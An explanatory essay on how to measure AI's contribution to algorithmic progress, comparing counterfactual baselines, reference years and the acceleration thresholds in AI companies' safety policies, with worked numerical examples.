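# Counterfactual baselines for measuring AI's contribution to algorithmic progress

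## What algorithmic progress is and why AI's share of it is hard to measure

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for building AI systems. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute (the computation used to train a model), or a higher capability with the same amount. Until a few years ago, human researchers did almost all of the work behind this progress. AI systems now do part of it, most visibly the programming, and several groups have tried to estimate how much this speeds up progress. An estimate such as "twice as fast" means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is counterfactual, which means that actual progress is compared with the progress researchers would have made without AI's help.

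### Efficiency, effective compute and the residual

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model needed 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score last year, and a model needs 33 units to reach it this year, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled.

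The same gain means that this year's 100 units of compute achieve what would have taken about 300 with last year's methods. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If the developer also uses four times as much compute, 400 units instead of 100, effective compute is 400 × 3 = 1,200 of last year's units, a twelvefold rise. A fourfold rise in compute is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year since 2010.

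Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it as a remainder. They use scaling laws, which are fitted relationships between compute and performance, to estimate how much improvement extra compute would have brought on its own, and they attribute the rest to better methods. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues set out in order to criticise it, capability is C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so one measures C and T and calculates A as C/T. Economists infer productivity in the same way, using the Solow residual, which is the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

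The method requires each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies often don't disclose training compute, so the estimates are imprecise. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's essay for the research group Epoch AI, lists the best-known estimate as 3x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 64x. That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For all of training, Ho's best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Estimates also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho points to image-recognition results in which the time for required compute to halve differs by up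 to a factor of ten between performance levels.

The remainder left after accounting for compute also includes everything else that contributes to progress, such as better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different pairings of the two. With the largest budget they tried, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling the remainder "algorithmic progress" for a similar reason. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less in large models, so their ratio probably does not apply to frontier models. Still, the term as people use it covers data work as well as algorithms in the narrow sense.

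Distillation adds a further distortion. It trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. Analysts normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so T omits the teacher's compute and the residual grows. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

### Why no single efficiency figure holds at every size

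In the example above, 33 units of compute now achieve what used to take 100, and 100 achieve what used to take 300. Both can be true only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important methods save different proportions at different scales.

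In one study, researchers swapped out the modern components of a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, one at a time. They measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to Transformers from the older LSTM design, gave a combined gain of 7.9x. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

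To look for the missing part, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at one level of error to 29x at a lower one. They extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute as training runs grow.

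The 3,360x figure is much less certain than the pattern behind it. None of the models in these scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and small errors in the LSTM's slope would change the result considerably. There is also some evidence against the pattern, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had allowed for scale-dependent gains in some of their statistical models and judged the effect negligible. But they were fitting curves to a patchy historical record, which I would not expect to settle the matter. A direct comparison of two designs at several sizes is better evidence that the effect exists.

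If it does exist, the residual can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. If A is 50 and T is 20, capability is 400 and the residual C/T is 20. If compute then doubles to 40 while the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 1,600 and the residual to 40. An analyst using the simple formula would wrongly report that algorithmic efficiency had doubled.

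The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, so measured against them the rate of progress is zero.

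### What "faster" can refer to

Research on AI methods uses staff time, experiment compute, data and AI assistance. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that most tests of AI's research ability cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. Experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas rather than for final training runs, is at least as large an input as staff time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. Few public estimates exist of what the laboratories spend on data. AI assistance runs on compute that a company could otherwise use for experiments.

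Because staff time is only one input, "AI speeds up research by X" can refer to three different quantities.

- **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of research staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, turns it into a question of indifference: how many times faster would everyone at the company have to work, with no AI assistance, for the company to be equally well off?
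- **The progress multiplier** is the rate of algorithmic progress with AI assistance divided by the rate under the baseline. It is normally smaller than the uplift, because people who work four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments.
- **Overall acceleration** is the rate of total capability improvement, from compute and algorithms together, divided by an earlier or counterfactual rate. Faster research does not by itself make training budgets grow faster, so this number tends to be smaller again.

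In Greenblatt's rough model, a researcher uplift of 4x becomes a progress multiplier of about 2.15x and an overall acceleration of about 1.75x. The exact figures depend on his guesses about how much compute limits research and how much of AI progress comes from algorithms.

Confusion between these quantities has already caused trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its technical staff estimated their own productivity gain from a new model at roughly 4x. In the same document, Anthropic put AI's effect on the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated an uplift of around 2.5x from the company's code output. He saw no conflict with Anthropic's statement about overall progress, because his estimate concerned the staff and overall progress also depends on compute.

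### Why the measurement needs a counterfactual

All three quantities compare the present with a baseline. The natural baseline would be the same company in the same year without AI assistance, but no such company exists. The company's own past does exist, but it differs from the present in many ways at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3x a year. More staff and chips would have sped up research even if AI systems had not helped researchers at all.

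In Kwa's example, if a company's compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached about 3.5x, its research would run about 5.1 times as fast as before, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two. Crediting AI with the whole speedup would overstate its contribution by a factor of about 2.5.

The most detailed attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), runs into the same difficulty. It found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at about twice their earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025. AI tools were already in use for part of that time. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not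 explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 80% estimate, unlike the historical comparison, addresses what AI contributed, but it is a judgement about how fast capabilities would have advanced without AI assistance, which nobody has observed.

Forecasters need that answer because faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this feedback, and the initial speed-up over the recent pace is one of its three key parameters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier because of METR's estimate. Companies need the answer because some safety policies now set thresholds on acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right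 now* (2026), Anthropic's threshold applies when progress doubles and AI, rather than compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

A world "without AI assistance" can be defined more or less strictly. A no-AI baseline excludes all AI assistance to researchers. A limited-AI baseline still allows AI systems to generate training data, act as teachers in distillation and serve as the subjects of experiments, but not to do any of the researchers' work. The limited-AI baseline is usually more informative, because synthetic data and distillation are now ordinary training methods, and measuring against a baseline without them would count their benefits as research done by AI.

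## Which uses of AI the baseline allows

The rule behind the limited-AI baseline comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, one of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), compares two imagined conditions for the leading company, one in which it uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress and one in which it is not allowed to. If a week of progress with AI would take N weeks without it, the progress multiplier is N.

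An appendix defines "without". AI systems may play only a "static role", either in "the training or design process (e.g. synthetic data generation, distillation)" or in experiments, for example as subjects. The company may not use AI to improve the training or design process, or to think up experiments, choose between them or carry them out more effectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their rules seem inelegant and invite readers to suggest better ones.

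The term "static" isn't defined, but it most naturally means that the AI system does a fixed job inside a procedure that people designed and only people change.

### The three permitted roles

**Generating training data.** Suppose researchers want their next model to be better at algebra. They write a script that has the current model attempt 10,000 problems twenty times each, discards attempts with wrong final answers, and adds the rest to the training data. The model wrote all of the new text, but its role is static because people chose algebra, picked the problems, set the number of attempts and decided what to discard. If the model had identified algebra as the weak point and written the script itself, it would have been doing research work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Microsoft's Phi series of small language models as a real example of using synthetic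 data.

**Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early distilled model, learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, BERT. According to Epoch AI, it has 40% fewer parameters than BERT. BERT's role was static, because people chose the student's design and the training procedure. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes describes a newer form, where the teacher has a lot of time to "think" and the student learns to do as well with less time. When the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, distillation is also a kind of synthetic data, and the baseline allows both.

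The baseline allows researchers to experiment on AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, swapped the modern components out of a small Transformer to see how much compute each one saved. The experiment needed the Transformer, but only as its subject, like a mouse in a drug trial. The same is true of a model that researchers train to test a new learning method.

### Why the baseline is not a ban on AI

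Kokotajlo and Lifland permit these roles because they want to count productivity gains only in "activities like those human researchers currently do", and no researcher's job is to be the network in a training run. A complete ban on AI would also make the comparison meaningless. A laboratory barred from running language models couldn't study them, so its rate of progress on them would be zero, and any multiplier measured against that rate would be infinite.

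A less drastic ban would let researchers train and test models but not use one model's output to train another. A laboratory under this ban could still make progress, but it would lose much of the modern training method, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are trained partly on text and grades generated by other models.

Suppose a laboratory's methods improve by 12 units a year. They would improve by 8 if AI did none of the research work, and by 3 if the laboratory also gave up synthetic data and distillation. The multiplier is 12/8 = 1.5 against the limited-AI baseline and 12/3 = 4 against the stricter one, though the AI systems do the same things in both cases. The 4 is a reasonable measure of what the company would lose if it couldn't use its models at all, but a poor measure of how much research AI does, because most of the drop from 12 to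 3 comes from losing training techniques. These techniques don't depend on AI that can do research. DistilBERT was produced by distillation in 2019, when no language model could have carried out a research project.

One drawback of the limited-AI baseline is that it largely excludes the benefit of better synthetic data. A stronger model can write better training data, which helps to produce a still stronger model, even if people do all the research. Because the baseline laboratory is allowed to use the same data generator, this benefit appears on both sides of the ratio and largely cancels. In a comment under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an *AI 2027* author explained that they had left new models' synthetic data out of the multiplier to focus on research skill, but was unsure that this was right and was open to changing it. The doubt is reasonable, because a forecaster who wants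 to know how fast AI will improve needs to count both research skill and synthetic data. Anyone who uses this multiplier therefore has to account for better synthetic data elsewhere in the forecast.

### Greenblatt's definition and the data-generation objection

Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures AI systems by researcher uplift, which expresses whatever the AI contributes as a gain in employee speed. The definition doesn't list which uses of AI count.

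A commenter pointed out that this could give absurd results for old models. Their example was a company whose staff work at double speed but may not use earlier models to generate training data or evaluate answers. The commenter wasn't sure whether this company could build a reasoning model as good as today's on the same budget, but thought it plausible that the current way of training reasoning models would not work at all. The company would then have to find another approach, which might be much worse, and the loss could outweigh the gain from faster staff.

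If so, the company would rather keep its old models than double the speed of its staff. Under Greenblatt's definition, the old models would then count as more than a 2x accelerator. The commenter's example was "GPT-4.1 or whatever AI" OpenAI used in training its first reasoning model. Nobody thought such a model helped research as much as a second shift of engineers would, so the commenter concluded that the definition should change.

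Greenblatt replied that he meant only AI accelerating work that employees "might do or would typically do". He pointed out that using AI systems to generate data or evaluate answers includes "literally running RL on AIs". In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. No employee would otherwise have produced those attempts, but Greenblatt would count the AI's contribution where employees would have written or graded the material themselves. He conceded that this makes the definition less precise.

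The reply deals with the commenter's example and comes close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, but the two differ on synthetic data that replaces handwritten data. Suppose an AI system writes 500 model answers that an engineer would otherwise have spent a week writing. Greenblatt would count the saved week as uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland permit synthetic data in the baseline, so, read literally, their multiplier excludes the saved week, even though writing those answers is just the kind of work they say they want to measure. Greenblatt's version fits their stated purpose better here, but theirs is easier to apply because nobody has to guess what employees would have done.

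The commenter then raised the opposite problem, that a model might fall short of 2x on Greenblatt's revised definition and still set off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. This might happen if the model were mediocre at the tasks people normally do but extremely good at mass-producing RL environments. An environment is a practice task for a model in training, together with a way of scoring the result, such as a broken program and tests that pass once the model has repaired it. The commenter thought this scenario unlikely in the short term.

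Suppose employees spend 10% of their time building environments and finish 200 a year. The new model builds those 200 at once, which gives everyone about 1.1 times as much time for other work. It then builds another 50,000 that the company would never have paid people to build, and training on them doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. If Greenblatt's reply covers only the environments that employees would actually have built, the uplift is about 1.1x, which leaves out the doubling from the other 50,000. If it covers any work of a kind that employees do, all 50,200 environments count and the uplift is very large. "Might do" suggests the broader reading, and "would typically do" suggests the narrower one.

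The progress multiplier handles this case better because it compares rates of progress, not hours of work. As long as writing environments counts as research work, the baseline laboratory has only its 200 handmade environments and the multiplier is 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected AI to change which research a company pursues. They ask readers to ignore such differences in kind and reduce everything to a single speed. That works for the 50,000 environments, which people could have built with enough time, but not for work that people could never have done. They note that the multiplier is then infinite in principle, and say they aren't sure how to handle this.

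The exchange also produced a possible fix, under which an AI system would reach the 2x level if it doubled the output of labour that humans would otherwise or typically do, or if overall AI progress was more than 1.5 times as fast, "due to AI usage, or maybe just for whatever reason". The environment-building model would meet the second condition. But if the speedup can happen for "whatever reason", a large purchase of chips could meet it too. If it must be "due to AI usage", someone has to decide whether generating data is a relevant use, which raises the original objection again.

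Greenblatt had offered the simpler alternative of measuring only how much AI accelerates research engineering. Researchers could test that in trials with and without AI. He expected this measure to become less meaningful over the longer term.

### Hard cases

Many uses of AI don't fit clearly under either heading. Allowing one of them in the baseline makes the imagined laboratory faster and the multiplier smaller. The size of the change depends on how much slower the laboratory would be without that use.

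Graders and reward models are the most important case for current training methods. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and an AI grader is typically a language model that marks answers against written criteria. *Takeoff Forecast* lists neither, but the baseline should allow both because they do a fixed job inside a training run, often on far more answers than any staff could read. Forbidding them would raise the multiplier sharply, possibly by more than all of AI's help with programming if the commenter was right about reasoning models. The baseline should not allow an AI system to write the criteria, because that determines what the next model should learn, or to interpret experimental results, because that is part of a researcher's job.

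Self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, is easier to classify. The baseline allows it because the model generates the data and is also the system being trained, and both roles are permitted. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned the game this way in 2017, without records of human games. A baseline that excluded self-play would count this training as AI help with research, and would credit AI with a large speed-up in game-playing research nearly a decade ago. In some newer versions of self-play, the model also creates the problems. This is still self-play if people have fixed the type of problem and the way of checking answers. A model that creates new types of task is designing its own training, which is research work.

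Automated architecture search, in which a program tries many variations on a network's design and keeps those that perform best, is harder to classify. *Takeoff Forecast* permits AI to play a static role in the design process but forbids using it to improve that process, and a search program arguably does both. It seems sensible to classify these programs by who decides what to search. If researchers list the possible designs and a program works through them, the program is a laboratory tool and the baseline can keep it. If a language model proposes designs, reads the results and proposes better ones, it is choosing and interpreting experiments, which the rule clearly forbids. The classification probably matters little for small design changes, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most of them save only a modest amount of compute. It would matter a great deal if an AI system found another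 change like the move to Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale.

The rule's wording is least helpful for AI-written training environments, which could count as synthetic data, which the baseline allows, or as research work, which it doesn't. Building them is better classed as research work, because an environment determines what a model practises and what counts as success, and engineers already spend their days building them. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat it this way in practice when they estimate how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher without AI's help. One of their cases depends on designing, building and testing new environments, which they guess would take one to four years "with human engineers doing the labor". An AI system that fills in 10,000 variations of a template that an engineer wrote is closer to a data generator, and the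 baseline can allow it.

If the baseline laboratory may use AI-written environments, the multiplier falls, and the commenter's model that mass-produces environments adds almost nothing to it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including environments, so this choice involves a lot of money.

The baseline allows distillation, but the teacher model may exist only because AI systems did some of the research behind it. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* raised a possible example from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the existing trend on the company's capabilities index, which suggests that the stronger Claude Mythos had not sped up the Opus line. But if Anthropic distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos, the commenter argued, the trend might have continued only because of Mythos. Whether Anthropic did this is speculation, but the same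 problem would arise with any teacher that could not have been built without AI's help.

Suppose AI assistance cut the time needed to build a teacher model from nine months to six, and distilling the teacher into a smaller model takes two months with or without AI. If the baseline laboratory starts with the finished teacher, both laboratories need two months, so AI's measured contribution to the smaller model is zero. If the baseline laboratory has to build its own teacher, it needs eleven months compared with the real laboratory's eight, a multiplier of about 1.4.

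Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two rates of progress from a shared starting point, so both laboratories begin with the teachers that exist on that day, and earlier AI assistance doesn't count. This suits a forecast. A measurement of how much of the past year's progress came from AI has to give the baseline laboratory the weaker or later teachers it would have built on its own, because using existing teachers would understate AI's contribution.

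### Whether gains from data and distillation count as algorithmic progress

Besides deciding which uses of AI the baseline laboratory keeps, one has to decide which improvements to measure. Researchers disagree about whether model gains from better training data count as algorithmic progress.

Many definitions of algorithmic progress include better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality and training techniques among the gains "often called algorithmic progress". Kokotajlo and Lifland define algorithmic progress as getting better at turning compute into capabilities, which also covers better data. Beren would instead model AI progress with separate terms for compute, algorithms and data, but concedes that the essay offers no detailed evidence for the size of the data term.

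Byrnes divides progress more finely and counts synthetic data and distillation as data-related improvements, a separate category. His main numerical example is nanochat, a recent small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimisations and 8x from better data. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But a large contribution from data is plausible, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked to by Reddit users and nanochat on carefully selected educational text.

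There is a good argument against separating data from algorithms at all. Better algorithms often produce the better data. In self-play, for example, the learning algorithm generates the training games. In reinforcement learning, a collection of practice tasks is useless until someone has invented a method that can learn from them, and the method is of little use without tasks, so no single division of the credit between them is correct.

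The case for separating them is stronger for distillation. Suppose a company trains a teacher with four times as much compute and changes nothing else. Its student will probably be better than last year's student of the same size, even though nobody has improved a method. Byrnes thinks this process explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, which he puts at about 3x a year. The invention of distillation was algorithmic progress, and so is any improvement in how it works. But a student's gain from a bigger teacher comes from the teacher's compute, which the usual accounting leaves out. Adding that compute would correct this, but then someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to each student, since the company may have wanted the teacher anyway.

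Distillation and synthetic data don't explain everything that analysts have called algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast rates of progress.

For the progress multiplier, consistency matters more than which definition one picks. Suppose that, with AI doing research work, a laboratory makes 4 units of progress a year from algorithms in the narrow sense and 4 from data and distillation. In the limited-AI baseline it would make 2 from algorithms and 3 from data and distillation. Dividing actual progress by baseline progress gives these multipliers:

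| | Baseline progress, including data and distillation (5) | Baseline progress, algorithms only (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual progress, including data and distillation (8)** | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| **Actual progress, algorithms only (4)** | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The consistent answers are 1.6 and 2.0. They differ because in this example AI labour helps more with algorithms than with data. If it helped equally with both, the answers would be the same. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) implicitly makes a similar assumption, that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, warns that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than this assumes. The inconsistent answers in the table are wrong. One is more than double the correct figure, and the other implies that AI slows research down.

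An analyst could easily make this mistake without noticing, by taking the current pace from a capabilities index and the baseline pace from older studies of pretraining. The index is built on benchmarks, while many of the older studies measured perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Byrnes expects better data to show up in benchmarks and practical uses but not in perplexity, so the current pace would include gains from data that the baseline pace leaves out.

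Byrnes's guesses about nanochat suggest how large the error could be. They put the gain over seven years at 100-fold excluding hardware, and 12.5-fold excluding both hardware and data. Because progress compounds, the rates should be compared by the logarithms of these gains, which are 2 and about 1.1. Their ratio is 1.8, so the mismatch alone would produce a multiplier of that size even if AI had done no research.

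An error of that size would matter, since Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Their estimate starts by comparing one company's pace with its own earlier pace, which should avoid the mismatch if capability is measured the same way in both periods. But it still depends on what counts as AI's contribution. So does Anthropic's safety threshold, because it excludes acceleration from what Cotra calls "other inputs". If a stronger model writes better training data and the next model arrives sooner as a result, the limited-AI baseline treats the data as another input. If a company treated the data as automation instead, the same speedup could put it over the threshold.

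## Which year's AI the baseline assumes

Under the limited-AI baseline, AI systems do none of the researchers' work. Many published estimates instead use a baseline in which researchers may use AI assistants released up to a certain year. The multiplier then depends on that year, because a laboratory with 2024's coding assistants works faster than one with none.

The date applies only to AI that does research work. The baseline laboratory can still use current models to generate data or as teachers in distillation. If it were limited to 2024's models for those jobs, the multiplier would again include the benefit of better synthetic data.

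### The versions in use

Greenblatt's researcher uplift is measured against a baseline with no AI assistance at all. *AI 2027* and related work by the same group use three different cutoff years. The group's survey of AI researchers asked about the speedup relative to having no AI released after 2022, so the baseline includes the first version of ChatGPT (November 2022) but not GPT-4 (March 2023). The baseline for the speedup figures on the scenario's website excludes AI released after 2023, and the one in the group's forecasting models also includes AI from 2024. Anthropic's safety policy refers instead to the pace of progress before AI contributed much.

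To see how much this matters, suppose a laboratory's methods now improve by 18.7 units a year.

| Baseline | Progress under the baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 10 | 1.87 |
| No AI released after 2022 | 10.2 | 1.83 |
| No AI released after 2023 | 10.5 | 1.78 |
| No AI released after 2024 | 11 | 1.70 |
| Actual pace before AI contributed much | 8 | 2.34 |

The top four rows describe today's laboratory with older tools or none. The bottom row describes the laboratory some years ago, when it had fewer staff and chips, so the 2.34 includes the growth in staff and chips as well as AI's help. The earlier pace could also have been higher than 10, since researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.

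### Why Lifland chose a recent year

In a public comment thread after *AI 2027* came out, a commenter asked why the group didn't use "no AI help" as the baseline, which seemed cleaner than asking people to remember how good old AI systems were. Eli Lifland replied that working without AI was longer ago, so it is harder to compare with, and that a baseline close to the present is easiest when thinking about future speedups.

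Lifland also found a recent baseline a little more convenient for forecasting models. These usually start from a recently observed pace, achieved with the tools of the time. In the table, that pace is 11 units a year with 2024's AI. If a forecaster expects progress with future AI to be three times as fast as with 2024's AI, the forecast is 33. If the threefold speedup is relative to no AI, the forecast should be 30, and multiplying the observed 11 by three would count the help from 2024's AI twice.

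The commenter objected that most readers would take the website's figures as relative to no AI, and would therefore underestimate how much AI was speeding up progress. The proposed fix was to label the baseline "2022/3 AI". Lifland wanted any rerun of the survey to use a 2023 baseline, but was unsure about adding the label to the website, because it would add complexity and few readers were likely to be confused in a way that mattered.

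I think the commenter was right about the label. The website listed a multiplier of 1.05x for December 2024. If 2023's AI was itself worth 1.05x over none, the multiplier relative to no AI was about 1.10x, and a reader who didn't notice the reference year would have missed half of the gain. The problem shrinks as AI improves, because the help from 2023's AI becomes a small part of the total. But labeling the reference year takes almost no effort, and Lifland acknowledged in the same exchange that the group's use of different years was confusing.

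### Combining figures with different reference years

Suppose progress is 1.1 times as fast with 2024's AI as with no AI, and 1.7 times as fast with today's AI as with 2024's. Progress with today's AI is then 1.1 × 1.7 = 1.87 times as fast as with no AI. The two multipliers can be multiplied because the rate with 2024's AI, which is 11 in the table's units, cancels in (11/10) × (18.7/11) = 18.7/10.

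Adding the two gains, 10% and 70%, would give 1.8, which is slightly too low. The error grows with larger gains, since a 2x gain followed by a 3x gain makes 6x, not 4x. Multiplying is also a mistake if the 1.7 was already relative to no AI. In that case 1.7 is the final answer, and today's AI gives a gain of only 1.7/1.1, or about 1.55x, over 2024's.

The 11 cancels only if it is the same quantity in both fractions, so both figures have to measure the same output. If the 1.1 is a progress multiplier and the 1.7 is a researcher uplift, their product has no meaning. A researcher uplift of 1.7x might multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by only 1.3, and the correct total would then be 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43.

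Both figures also have to hold the same inputs fixed. An estimate of 1.1x made in 2024 applies to a laboratory with 2024's staff, chips and research problems, while the 1.7x applies to the laboratory of 2026. Multiplying them assumes that 2024's AI would still be worth 1.1x in the later laboratory. It might be worth more if the company's chips have grown faster than its staff, because staff time would then be scarcer relative to compute and a tool that saves it would be more valuable. If 2024's AI were worth 1.2x in the 2026 laboratory, the total would be 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04.

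The commenter asked Lifland why the website gave 1.05x for a date close to that of the survey, when the survey had given 1.2x. Lifland mentioned the different reference years as one reason. By the same arithmetic, they would explain the whole gap only if the AI released in 2023 had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, over earlier AI. Lifland thought that 2023's AI wasn't particularly useful and that the answers probably weren't very sensitive to the year. Most of the gap therefore has to come from something else, such as Lifland's view that researchers underestimate how much of a labour speedup is lost before it reaches overall progress.

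### Reference points in company safety policies

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set a threshold for acceleration of AI research, and each uses a different reference point.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". This is close to researcher uplift, because it concerns what the staff can do, not how fast models improve. OpenAI's researchers already had AI tools in 2024, so the baseline presumably includes those tools, although OpenAI does not say so.

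A model can reach the Critical level by being a superhuman research scientist. It can also do so by causing a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that the 2024 progress took about 20 weeks. OpenAI commits to halting further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the speed test isn't measurable, because OpenAI doesn't define "generational" or "several months" and gives no way to compare one release with another.

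The framework may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The High level was still in use in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included evaluations for it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the two new models, reached High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

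Anthropic has changed its reference point within the past year. In February 2026, its policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that some readers had taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but the company meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, no longer specifies any years. Its threshold requires progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest "extended" rate it has observed (over at least three model generations), both "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research rather than more staff, more compute or a general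 rise in productivity. Cotra still described this as the latest version in November, and reported that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

"Twice as fast" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a baseline year, so effective compute grows 9x. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81x, so a laboratory progressing twice as fast would need to reach 81x in one year. Doubling the 9 would give only 18x a year, which is about 1.3 times the baseline rate (log 18 / log 9).

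The requirement to beat an observed rate as well as an expected one settles a question that Anthropic faced before the July revision. If progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI, the counterfactual multiplier is high, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the current trend may well continue. This is sensible for a warning system, but it means that a company could get most of its progress from AI and still be below the threshold.

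With the years dropped, the end of the reference period depends on a judgement about when AI's contributions became significant. Because the policy uses the fastest earlier rate, a later end date can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. METR's earlier period includes months when AI tools were already in use, so it may not match the one the policy describes.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the least specific threshold. A model reaches it if Google has used the model to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no year or number, and doesn't say whether "AI progress" means its own or the whole field's. This leaves room for judgement but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

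These companies switch to other reference points when they assess help with weapons. For some biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. A phrase like "relative to baseline" can therefore mean different things within a single document.

### One laboratory, different verdicts

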